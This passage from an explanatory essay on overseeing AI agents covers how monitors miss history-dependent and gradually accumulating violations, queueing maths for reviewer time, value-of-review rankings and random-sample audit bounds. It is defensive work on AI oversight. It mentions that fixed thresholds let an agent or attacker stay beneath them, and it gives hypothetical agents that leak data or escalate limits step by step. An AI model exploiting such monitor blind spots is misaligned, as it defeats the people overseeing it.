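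Cong and colleagues also tested several existing safeguards. The table compares violations that are visible in the action itself with those that depend on earlier events.

| Safeguard | Visible violations missed | History-dependent violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 92% | 100% |
| Rules applied to each step | 76% | 100% |
| Language model judging the current action | 25% | 67% |
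| Rules applied to the whole history | 50% | 92% |
| Agent that reasons about the history | 17% | 39% |

A safeguard needs to interpret the history as well as have access to it. The rules in the fourth row had access to every earlier step but still missed 92% of the history-dependent violations, because they didn't work out what those steps meant for the final action. Auto mode's 17% miss rate came mostly from a related error, misjudging whether the user had already agreed to the action.

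The researchers deliberately chose final actions that looked harmless, so the 9% doesn't measure how monitors perform on ordinary work. The violations also include leaks and unauthorised edits that would be far from catastrophic. The researchers used a language model to score the safeguards, although its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

An audit of a real marketing agent suggests that the problem also occurs outside invented cases. Over four weeks, the usual check of outcomes gave a violation rate of 8%, but the rate was 61% when Cong and colleagues took earlier events into account. Much of the gap came from cases where a reviewer could still act because the harm hadn't happened yet, such as a draft that contained restricted information but had not left the company.

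### Harm built from small steps

Scoring actions separately can also miss harm that builds up gradually, as in the earlier example of three agents that together leaked customer records. Suppose an agent raises the limit for automatic refunds by 5% each week in response to customer complaints. Each change is small and reversible, and might score 1 out of 10. After a year the limit is more than 12 times as high, and the company is exposed to fraud on a scale that nobody approved. A monitor that sends only actions scoring 7 or higher to a reviewer would send none of the 52 changes.

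*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) recommends looking for this kind of harm across many interactions. A fixed threshold also gives an agent or attacker a reason to stay below it.

One remedy is to keep a running record of what the agent has done and judge each new action against it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested such a system on tasks involving email, cloud documents and purchasing. The full system detected 86.2% of the violations that built up over several steps, compared with 20.0% without the running record and 60.0% without links showing where information came from. It also stopped some legitimate work, as one agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the system and 104 without it.

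People can miss cumulative harm too. Even with a redesigned approval screen, participants in the same study wrongly approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, though they approved more with the ordinary screen. When a violation depended on a connection between several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

### Upgrading uncertain flags

A monitor can place a flag in a higher tier when its severity is unclear. In Hamburg this reduced missed cases without improving the average wait. Reviewers in the invented company can open only 400 flags, so each flag that moves into the top 400 pushes another out. Upgrading a flag therefore helps only if it is more likely to be dangerous than the one it replaces.

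Treating uncertain actions as severe disrupts more harmless work when records are incomplete, because more of that work is then uncertain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a rule that blocked every uncertain action under incomplete logging, and agents completed only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks. A narrower rule would raise a flag's severity only if the missing fact determines whether the harm is reversible. For example, the monitor should treat deleting a database as severe if the records don't show whether the database has a backup.

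### Deadlines for low tiers

A maximum wait protected missed patients in Hamburg because radiologists there read every scan. The same rule could be disastrous in an overloaded queue. If the invented company moved every flag to the front once it had waited a week, overdue flags would soon fill all 400 daily reviews, and nobody would open a new flag, no matter how severe it was.

The company could avoid this by having software rescore a low-tier flag when its deadline arrives and send it to a person only if the new score is higher. Rescoring helps most if the software has new information by then, such as a user complaint or an attempt to restore deleted data, because rescoring the same inputs would mostly repeat the original mistakes.

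### Reviewing whole sessions

Looking at a whole session can reveal a dangerous history or an accumulation of small steps. It also avoids the buildup of false alarms that comes from judging every step. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless 100-step sessions.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well AI models find errors in long arguments. Models missed 42.2% of the flawed arguments when they judged one step at a time and 38.3% when they saw the whole argument. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the step-by-step method, because those models couldn't see later steps that might have helped them. When checking step by step, the weakest model also raised false alarms on 82% of the sound arguments, while Claude Fable 5 did so on only 3%.

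Reviewing a session only after it ends may be too late to prevent harm. *StepSafe* (2026) argues that a monitor needs to learn both whether an action is unsafe and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. A practical compromise is to review the session so far just before any action that affects the outside world or can't be undone. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with external effects before they run, and checking lower-risk internal ones later or by sampling. Their check typically took 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.0028 per action, far less than a human review.

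### Second looks at low-scoring flags

Finally, reviewers can open some of the flags with the lowest severity scores. At the invented company, about six dangerous flags a month go unopened. The table compares three ways to look for them.

| Second look | Extra flags people open each day | Dangerous flags found each month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random from all 600 unopened flags | 20 | 0.2 |
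| 20 chosen at random from the 100 just below the cut-off | 20 | 0.6 |
| Software checks all 600 against the agent's history | About 36 | 3 |

The second row assumes that half of the misjudged flags narrowly missed the cut-off. The third assumes that the software detects half of the dangerous flags, well below the 96% in *LatentRiskBench*, and wrongly passes 6% of the harmless ones on to people. At the price Cong and colleagues report, checking all 600 would cost less than two dollars a day. In each case, the extra human reviews take time from other flags.

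Random selection finds very few dangerous flags, but it is the only one of the three methods that can give an unbiased estimate of how often the score is wrong. One of the others depends on the score being nearly right, and the other depends on the software detecting the danger, so neither would reveal a type of harm that both systems miss.

The company can add to this estimate by searching for the consequences of its scoring mistakes, as Sax and colleagues did with hospital records. An agent's action that scored low but led to an emergency restore, a revoked password or a customer complaint probably deserved a higher tier. Software could search every low-tier flag for such events, and reviewers would need to check only a sample of the results. This can't undo the harm, but it lets the company correct the score before the same mistake leads to something worse.

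## How should a fixed auditing budget be divided?

Each hour that reviewers spend looking for scoring mistakes leaves one less hour for severe flags. A company can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out how long each kind of flag waits under a given arrangement. To decide how many hours to spend on each kind, it also needs to estimate what a review is worth.

### One reviewer

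Suppose one reviewer handles 10 flags an hour, so a review takes six minutes on average. Flags arrive at random, with an average of nine minor flags an hour and one severe flag every ten hours. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so about 63% of reviews take less than six minutes and 5% take more than 18.

If the reviewer takes flags in order of arrival, the average wait before a review starts is:

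average wait = average review time × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of the reviewer's time that flags take up, which is 91%. The wait is 6 × 0.91 ÷ 0.09, or about 61 minutes, for minor and severe flags alike. Flags wait this long even though the reviewer is free for 9% of the day, because they sometimes arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to review them. With 5 minor flags an hour, the wait would be about six minutes.

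Now suppose the reviewer finishes the flag in hand and then takes any severe flag first. The formulas for this case go back to *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, a paper from the 1950s, and Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of university teaching notes, derives them step by step:

severe wait = r ÷ (1 − s)

minor wait = r ÷ [(1 − s) × (1 − b)]

Severe flags take up a share s of the reviewer's time, here 1%. The average time until the reviewer finishes the current flag is r, counting zero when they are free. With exponential review times, a review in progress has another six minutes left on average, however long it has already taken. A review is in progress 91% of the time, so r is about 5.5 minutes. Severe flags therefore wait about 5.5 minutes, and minor ones still wait about 61.

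Sorting delays minor flags so little here because severe flags are rare. Each severe flag waits about 55 minutes less, while the 90 minor flags that arrive for every severe one each wait about 37 seconds longer. Virtamo explains in *Priority queues* that shortening the wait for one class of work unavoidably lengthens it for another.

A severe flag filed as minor waits 61 minutes, the same as the minor flags. If the severity score misfiles one severe flag in ten, the average wait for severe flags doubles to about 11 minutes, and the misfiled flags account for more than half of that average.

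Overtriage can also delay the review of severe flags. Suppose the company moves three of the nine minor flags an hour into the severe tier, and this cuts the share of severe flags that are misfiled from 10% to 5%. Flags in the severe tier then wait about 8 minutes, and those left in the low tier wait 88. Although fewer severe flags are misfiled, their average wait rises from 11 minutes to 12.

*Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* recommends a separate middle group for cases that nobody can classify with confidence. If this group took only one flag an hour but included half of the severe flags that the score would have misfiled, the average wait for severe flags would fall to about 9 minutes. Most of the improvement comes from moving one flag an hour instead of three, so the middle group needs to stay small.

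### Interruptions and long reviews

Severe flags wait an average of 5.5 minutes, nearly all of it while the reviewer finishes a minor flag. If the reviewer puts the minor flag aside immediately, the average wait for severe flags falls to about four seconds, and the wait for minor flags barely changes. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can resume the minor flag without losing their place, but one interruption every ten hours would add little work even if they had to start again.

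Priority also keeps the wait for severe flags short when minor flags arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them. If 15 minor flags arrived every hour, their backlog would grow without limit, but severe flags would still wait only about six minutes. This is why the invented company can open its most severe flags quickly while leaving 600 others unopened every day.

Unpredictable review times make every queue slower. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the wait depends on both the average review time and how much review times vary. Suppose 90% of reviews take two minutes and 10% take 42. The average is still six minutes, but the wait in arrival order rises from 61 minutes to about two and a half hours. If severe flags go first, they wait 14 minutes, because a severe flag is quite likely to arrive in the middle of a 42-minute review. A company that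 measures only average review time would see no difference between the two cases.

### Pooled and reserved reviewers

Two such reviewers can handle 20 flags an hour. Suppose they receive 15 minor flags and 0.1 severe ones. If they share a single queue, a flag has to wait only when both are busy, which happens about 65% of the time. The formulas are:

average wait in arrival order = chance that both are busy ÷ (flags they can handle per hour − flags that arrive per hour)

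average severe wait with priority = chance that both are busy ÷ [flags they can handle per hour × (1 − s)]

With two reviewers, s is 0.5%, the share of their combined time that severe flags take up.

| Arrangement | Severe flags wait | Minor flags wait |
|---|---|---|
| Shared queue, arrival order | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Shared queue, severe first | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| One reviewer reserved for severe flags | 4 seconds | Longer every hour |

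Reserving one of the two reviewers for severe flags shortens the wait for each severe flag by about two minutes. But the other reviewer then gets 15 flags an hour and can handle only 10, so the backlog grows by 40 in an eight-hour day, while the reserved reviewer has nothing to do 99% of the time. Letting severe flags interrupt either reviewer would bring the severe wait close to zero without creating a backlog.

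By the same arithmetic, the invented company's separate channel has no spare capacity. Two of the ten reviewers handle the 80 most severe flags each day, and 80 is the most they can open, so they keep up only if they are never idle. If the flags arrive at random over the day, the two reviewers will fall behind. Reserving three reviewers would keep the average wait to about five minutes. If all ten shared one queue and took the 80 most severe flags first, those flags would wait about a minute and a half on average.

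Pooling is not always faster. Smith and Whitt proved in *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems* (1981) that combining separate systems improves efficiency when their jobs take similar amounts of time, but warned that it may not when job lengths differ. Van Dijk and van der Sluis showed in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (2008) that pooling two equally busy agents who take the same kind of call cuts the average wait by at least half. Their next example gives one agent 50 one-minute calls an hour and the other five ten-minute calls.

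| Arrangement | Short calls wait | Long calls wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared queue | 6.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Separate queues | 2.5 minutes | 25.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Separate, but a free long-call agent takes short calls | 1.8 minutes | 25.2 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Separate, with help when the other queue gets long | 2.2 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

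Separate queues reduce the average wait because short calls no longer get stuck behind long ones. But the wait for long calls rises from 6 minutes to 25, and severe flags, like the possible data leak in the earlier example, are often long calls. Even in the last row, which has the lowest average, long calls wait longer than they would in the shared queue. A company should therefore judge each arrangement by how long severe flags wait rather than by the average wait.

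Reserved staff can also take on each other's work once it has waited a short time. The Dutch motoring association ANWB had four regional call centres, which together answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds. Sending every waiting call to any free agent in the country raised this to 98%, but 60% of calls went to someone who knew less about the caller's region. When ANWB let calls move to another region only after 28 seconds, it answered 96% within 30 seconds and 20% of calls moved. This supports the earlier suggestion of passing a severe flag to any free reviewer only after it has waited too long.

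People may also work differently when they have their own queue. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* examined an emergency department's records from 2007 to 2010. When patients were assigned to a particular doctor's queue instead of a shared one, waiting times fell by 9% and total length of stay fell by 17%, relative to a comparison group. Interviews suggested that doctors managed the flow of patients more actively when the patients were clearly theirs. Queueing formulas would have predicted a longer wait, so the change in behaviour more than made up for the loss of pooling. It is unknown whether reviewers of agents would respond in this way, and they have less to manage once a review is over.

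### What the formulas leave out

Most importantly, the formulas leave out the reviewer's attention, so they treat a review at the end of a long queue as equal to one on a quiet morning. In their model of people checking AI output, Bartolucci and Vivo found that a reviewer who wants to limit everyone's waiting time should respond to a longer queue by checking fewer items and spending less time on each. The queue gets shorter, but more mistakes get through. This is a mathematical result that assumes a rational reviewer, and they did not observe real reviewers.

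The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* adds reviewer fatigue, at an assumed rate. When the reviewer started to tire after 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the monitor sent every action for review. The share was lowest, at 22%, when the monitor sent 72% of actions. When the reviewer tired after 10 reviews, 69% got through if every action was sent, and the lowest share was 56%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which escalating selected cases also outperformed blanket oversight, detecting about 15% more true positives at the same low false-alarm rate.

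Too little work can also reduce attention. The reserved reviewer in the earlier example sees one severe flag every ten hours and almost nothing in between. The four-second wait given by the formula assumes that the reviewer is still at the desk and alert.

The reviewer's working hours can matter far more than the order of the queue. If agents run day and night but the reviewer works from nine to five on weekdays, a severe flag that arrives at a random moment waits 15 hours on average for the reviewer to start work. Sorting the queue saves only 55 minutes. An on-call reviewer could cover the gap, but even at 0.1 severe flags an hour, they would get about 13 calls a week outside office hours.

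Real flags also come in bursts. A single faulty agent might raise 30 flags in a minute, which gives one reviewer three hours of work. Grouping those flags into one case would help more than hiring another reviewer, who would be idle on most other days.

The average wait can be short even when many reviews are late. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for enforcing rules on agents while they run, uses the same queueing model and compares the wait with how long someone has to undo the action. In one example, an agent needs a manager's approval for any purchase of at least €50,000, and the system refuses the purchase if nobody answers within ten minutes.

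Severe flags wait 5.5 minutes on average when a single reviewer takes them first, well under the ten-minute limit. But about 17% of them would still exceed the limit, and the system would refuse those actions without review. If severe flags could interrupt the reviewer, almost none would wait that long. Besanson's rule suits purchases, which can usually wait, better than urgent repairs.

### A simulated audit queue

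*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) compared arrival order with risk order directly. In a simulated disaster, AI models decided which patients got a hospital bed. The patients came in pairs that differed only in one irrelevant attribute, such as nationality, so any difference in their treatment was a sign of bias. Separate AI auditors then checked the decisions.

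With enough capacity, the auditors reviewed every biased outcome. When Arslan limited them to one review per time step, they reviewed 65.6%. Arslan then reran the same cases with the same limit, but had the auditors start with decisions that denied care or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute.

| Order of review | Biased outcomes reviewed | Biased outcomes caught | Caught, of those reviewed |
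|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 65.6% | 56.2% | 86% |
| Highest estimated risk first | 91.7% | 79.2% | 86% |

Changing the order made auditors more likely to open a case but no more likely to recognize a biased outcome once they had opened it, as expected from the arithmetic for a sorted queue. The rise in cases reviewed was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the rise in cases caught was not (p = 0.092), because the comparison included only a few dozen biased outcomes.

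The auditors were copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small language model, so their steady recognition under pressure is no evidence that people's recognition would stay steady too. The risk estimate could also use an unusually direct clue, since a stated reason that mentions nationality is a strong sign of nationality bias. Dangerous agent actions often look ordinary, so a risk score for them would probably recover less of the lost coverage.

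### What a review is worth

If reviewers will eventually open every flag, they only have to choose the order. The Technion notes prove that when the cost of waiting rises steadily, it is best to rank each kind of flag by the cost of a minute's delay divided by the average review time. Suppose a data leak costs $300 a minute and takes 20 minutes to review, while a runaway computing job costs $100 a minute and takes two. The scores are 15 and 50, so the reviewer should start with the job. The leak then costs an extra $600, but if the reviewer started with the leak, the job would cost an extra $2,000.

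Severity tiers are a rough version of such a ranking. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* studied queues in which nobody knows for certain which cases are urgent. When the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, ranking every case by its probability of being urgent works better than sorting cases into any fixed number of tiers. But in simulations where the harm accelerated, that ranking performed poorly and a simple two-tier system did well. Under a pure ranking, a case with a low score can wait a very long time, which is especially damaging if the harm is accelerating. Harm from agents often has a deadline, such as the expiry of the last backup, so a company should be wary of a ranking that ignores how long a flag has waited.

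An overloaded team has a different problem, because it will never open most of its flags. It needs to estimate how much harm each review would prevent:

value of a review = chance that the action is dangerous × harm it would do × chance that the reviewer can still prevent the harm ÷ review time

The table applies this formula to three invented flags.

| Flag | Chance of danger | Harm | Chance of preventing it | Review time | Value per minute |
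|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data sent outside the company | 2% | $1,000,000 | 10% | 20 minutes | $100 |
| Deletion of backups, awaiting approval | 1% | $500,000 | 90% | 10 minutes | $450 |
| Wrongly named file | 50% | $20 | 100% | 1 minute | $10 |

Reviewing the backups is most valuable because nobody has deleted them yet, so a reviewer could still prevent their loss. Sorting the queue by the chance of a violation would put the file name first instead, and sorting it by severity would put the data first.

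Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar formula, which multiplies risk, severity and the ease of intervening, then divides by review cost. They used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and planted errors in half of the answers. With time to review only 144 answers, they compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by value.

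| Measure | Ranked by risk | Ranked by value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Wrong answers left unreviewed, weighted by severity | 55% | 67% |

With either ranking, 144 reviews found about as many wrong answers as they could. But changing only the order of review, from the risk ranking to the value ranking, raised the number of those wrong answers that the available evidence could correct from 43 to about 102.

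The last row matters for catastrophic actions because it shows that the value ranking left more severe errors unreviewed. The ranking favoured wrong numbers, which were easy to correct but had the lowest severity. It selected none of the answers that exaggerated the scope of a finding for review, though these were more serious, because they were hard to fix. This happened partly because severity scores ran only from 1 to 3, while ease scores ran from 0.09 to 1. If a catastrophe is scored as thousands of times worse than a wrongly named file, ease can't outweigh severity in this way.

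Park and colleagues set the severity and ease scores by hand. They also gave every review the same cost, so they didn't fully test dividing by cost. When they raised the inputs to the ease scores by 0.2, the value ranking did slightly worse than the risk ranking. No people reviewed the answers, and the researchers gave credit only for corrections. But someone reviewing an agent's action can often just refuse it, which is easy even if working out the right alternative is hard.

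The formula also depends on guesses about very rare events. If someone raises the estimated harm from the data leak to $10 million, its score rises from $100 a minute to $1,000, which puts it ahead of the backups. A company could use the formula to order flags within a tier, while guaranteeing a review for any action that might be catastrophic.

### How much a random sample can prove

A company can detect a failing severity score by checking random flags from the low tier, but a clean result only limits how common dangerous flags are likely to be there. If reviewers check n random flags and find none dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous flags is about 3 ÷ n. For 300 flags, the bound is 1%, because if the true share were higher, a sample of that size would include at least one dangerous flag more than 95% of the time.

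The invented company leaves 600 low-scoring flags unopened each day, so a bound of 1% allows for up to six dangerous flags among them. That is three times as many as the company believes its monitor raises per day in total. A clean sample of 300 therefore can't rule out that most of the dangerous flags receive low scores.

To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 flags without finding a dangerous one. At 12 minutes per flag, that would take all ten reviewers 75 working days, and they would probably find some dangerous flags anyway. If the score misjudges one dangerous flag every five days, about 1 in 3,000 unopened flags is dangerous, so a sample of 30,000 would contain around ten. A sample of 300 would contain none about 90% of the time.

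Both bounds assume that reviewers recognise every danger in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, the bound from 300 flags rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The company can collect the sample at 20 flags a day for 15 days, but it has to start again if it changes the monitor or the agents, because the old flags no longer represent the new flags.

A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling the kinds of action that could do the most harm. Suppose 10 of the 600 flags each day involve sending data outside the company. If reviewers check 300 flags from this group and find none that are dangerous, the bound is again 1%, but that now means at most one dangerous flag every ten days. This sample doesn't cover the other 590 daily flags, so some of the checks should still come from the whole tier.

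### Dividing 40 hours

Suppose the reviewer who handles ten flags an hour has a 40-hour week, and the monitor raises 200 severe flags and 1,800 minor ones. The reviewer sets aside two hours for 20 random checks and two hours for 20 seeded tests. Opening every severe flag once takes 20 hours and catches 80% of the dangerous ones among them. That leaves 16 hours, which could go to either of two uses:

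- A second look at severe flags. Looking at all 200 again would take 20 hours and raise recognition from 80% to 90%.
- The 200 minor flags with the highest scores. Opening them all would also take 20 hours. They include half of the dangerous flags that the score has misfiled, and the reviewer recognises 80% of those they open.

The better choice depends on undertriage, which here means the share of dangerous flags scored as minor. The table shows the share of all dangerous flags that the reviewer catches, excluding the few that random checks might find.

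| Undertriage | 36 hours on severe flags, none on minor | 28 hours on severe, 8 on minor | 20 hours on severe, 16 on minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| 20% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 34% | 58% | 61% | 64% |

If undertriage is 10%, the reviewer should spend all 16 hours on second looks. At 20%, the two uses are equally good. At 34%, about the rate at which the Californian triage nurses placed critically ill patients too low, all 16 hours should go to minor flags. The switch is abrupt only because the example treats every hour spent on the same use as equally useful. In practice, the minor flags closest to the cut-off would be more useful to check than the rest, so the best split would shift gradually as undertriage rises.

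The switching point depends on the other assumptions. If dangerous actions misfiled as minor tend to do half as much harm as other dangerous actions, undertriage has to reach 33% before auditing minor flags is the better use of time. If software could pick 200 minor flags that included three-quarters of the misfiled actions, the switching point would fall to about 14%.

The reviewer needs to know the rate of undertriage to use such a table, and seeded tests are the quickest way to measure it. Sending 20 tests a week through the ordinary sorting gives 100 results in five weeks. About 10 would end up in the minor tier if undertriage is 10%, and about 34 if it is 34%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. However, real dangers may be harder to score than invented ones, so the estimate could be too low.

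Random checks find dangerous actions misfiled as minor far too rarely for this purpose, as in the earlier examples. They are still worth keeping because they could reveal a large failure that nobody thought to test for, such as a new monitor version that files dozens of data leaks a week as minor.

At 10% undertriage, spending the four hours of checks and tests on second looks instead would raise the share of dangerous flags caught only from 79% to 81%. A wrong guess about undertriage can do more harm, since choosing the wrong column lowers that share by about four percentage points in the first row and six in the last. Improving the score would help most, because cutting undertriage from 34% to 10% would raise the share caught from 64% to 79% with no extra review time.
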